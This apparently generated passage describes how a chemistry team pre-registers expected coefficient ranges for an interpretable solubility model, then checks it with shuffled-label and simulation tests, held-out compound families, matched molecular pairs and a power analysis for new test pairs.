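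Before fitting the final head, the team writes down the coefficients they expect. For cLogP, they choose a range of −1.25 to −0.5, which covers Delaney's coefficient and the slopes from the General Solubility Equation and Hansch's work. For molecular weight and aromatic proportion, they allow half to twice Delaney's values. They make no prediction for rotatable bonds, since two fits to Delaney's data gave coefficients that differed by a factor of about 20. Delaney's equation is a fair source for these ranges only if the company's compounds were not in Delaney's data. The team also sets aside two chemical families and all matched pairs.

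Next, they fit the head and repeat the procedure with 99 sets of shuffled solubilities. If any shuffled model fits as well as the real one, they stop and collect more data. Otherwise, they generate artificial solubilities from the real concept scores, using known coefficients and realistic noise, and run the procedure 100 times. A coefficient is too uncertain to interpret if its estimated sign is wrong in more than five of these runs, or if its sign changes across bootstrap samples or reasonable penalties. To reduce that uncertainty, they add compounds in which the correlated concepts vary separately.

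The chemists look at the expected ranges only at this point. If the coefficients fall within them, the model goes on to the next test. If one falls outside, as a coefficient of −0.2 on cLogP would, they look for a cause, such as noise in the score or a narrow set of compounds. Any explanation they find is a hypothesis to test on new data.

The model's results on the two families they set aside determine where the company can use it. If the errors are about as small as before, the company can use the predictions for similar families. If the model ranks the compounds correctly but its values are far off, as with the boron compounds, the company should use it only to rank compounds within a family. If the ranking is also wrong, the model is suitable only for the kinds of compound it was trained on.

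The matched pairs test whether the coefficients can guide changes to a molecule. If the company has too few pairs, it can look for more in published data. For instance, *Deep understanding of structure–solubility relationship for a diverse set of organic compounds* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2011) derived pairs from 2,794 compounds with measured solubility. For each type of structural change, the chemists compare the change in the property that the coefficients imply with the measured one. Where the two agree, they can use the model to choose which compounds to make. If the two disagree when a methyl group is added to amides, the chemists exclude that type of change or add a concept for molecular shape, then test the new version on other pairs.

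Finally, chemists make new pairs of compounds to test the model's predictions. The most useful pairs are those for which the model and a plausible rival, such as one that relies mainly on molecular weight, predict different changes from one compound to the other. If the predictions differ by 0.3 log units and the measured changes have a standard deviation of 0.6, about 32 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The laboratory measures both compounds in each pair by the same method, without knowing the predictions.

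If the average change matches the model's prediction and rules out the rival's, the chemists can use the coefficients to plan this type of change in these families. If it matches the rival's, they can still use the model's predictions where it passed the earlier tests, but they should stop using its coefficients to guide design. If it matches neither, both models are probably missing something that affects solubility, and the chemists can start looking for it in the new pairs.
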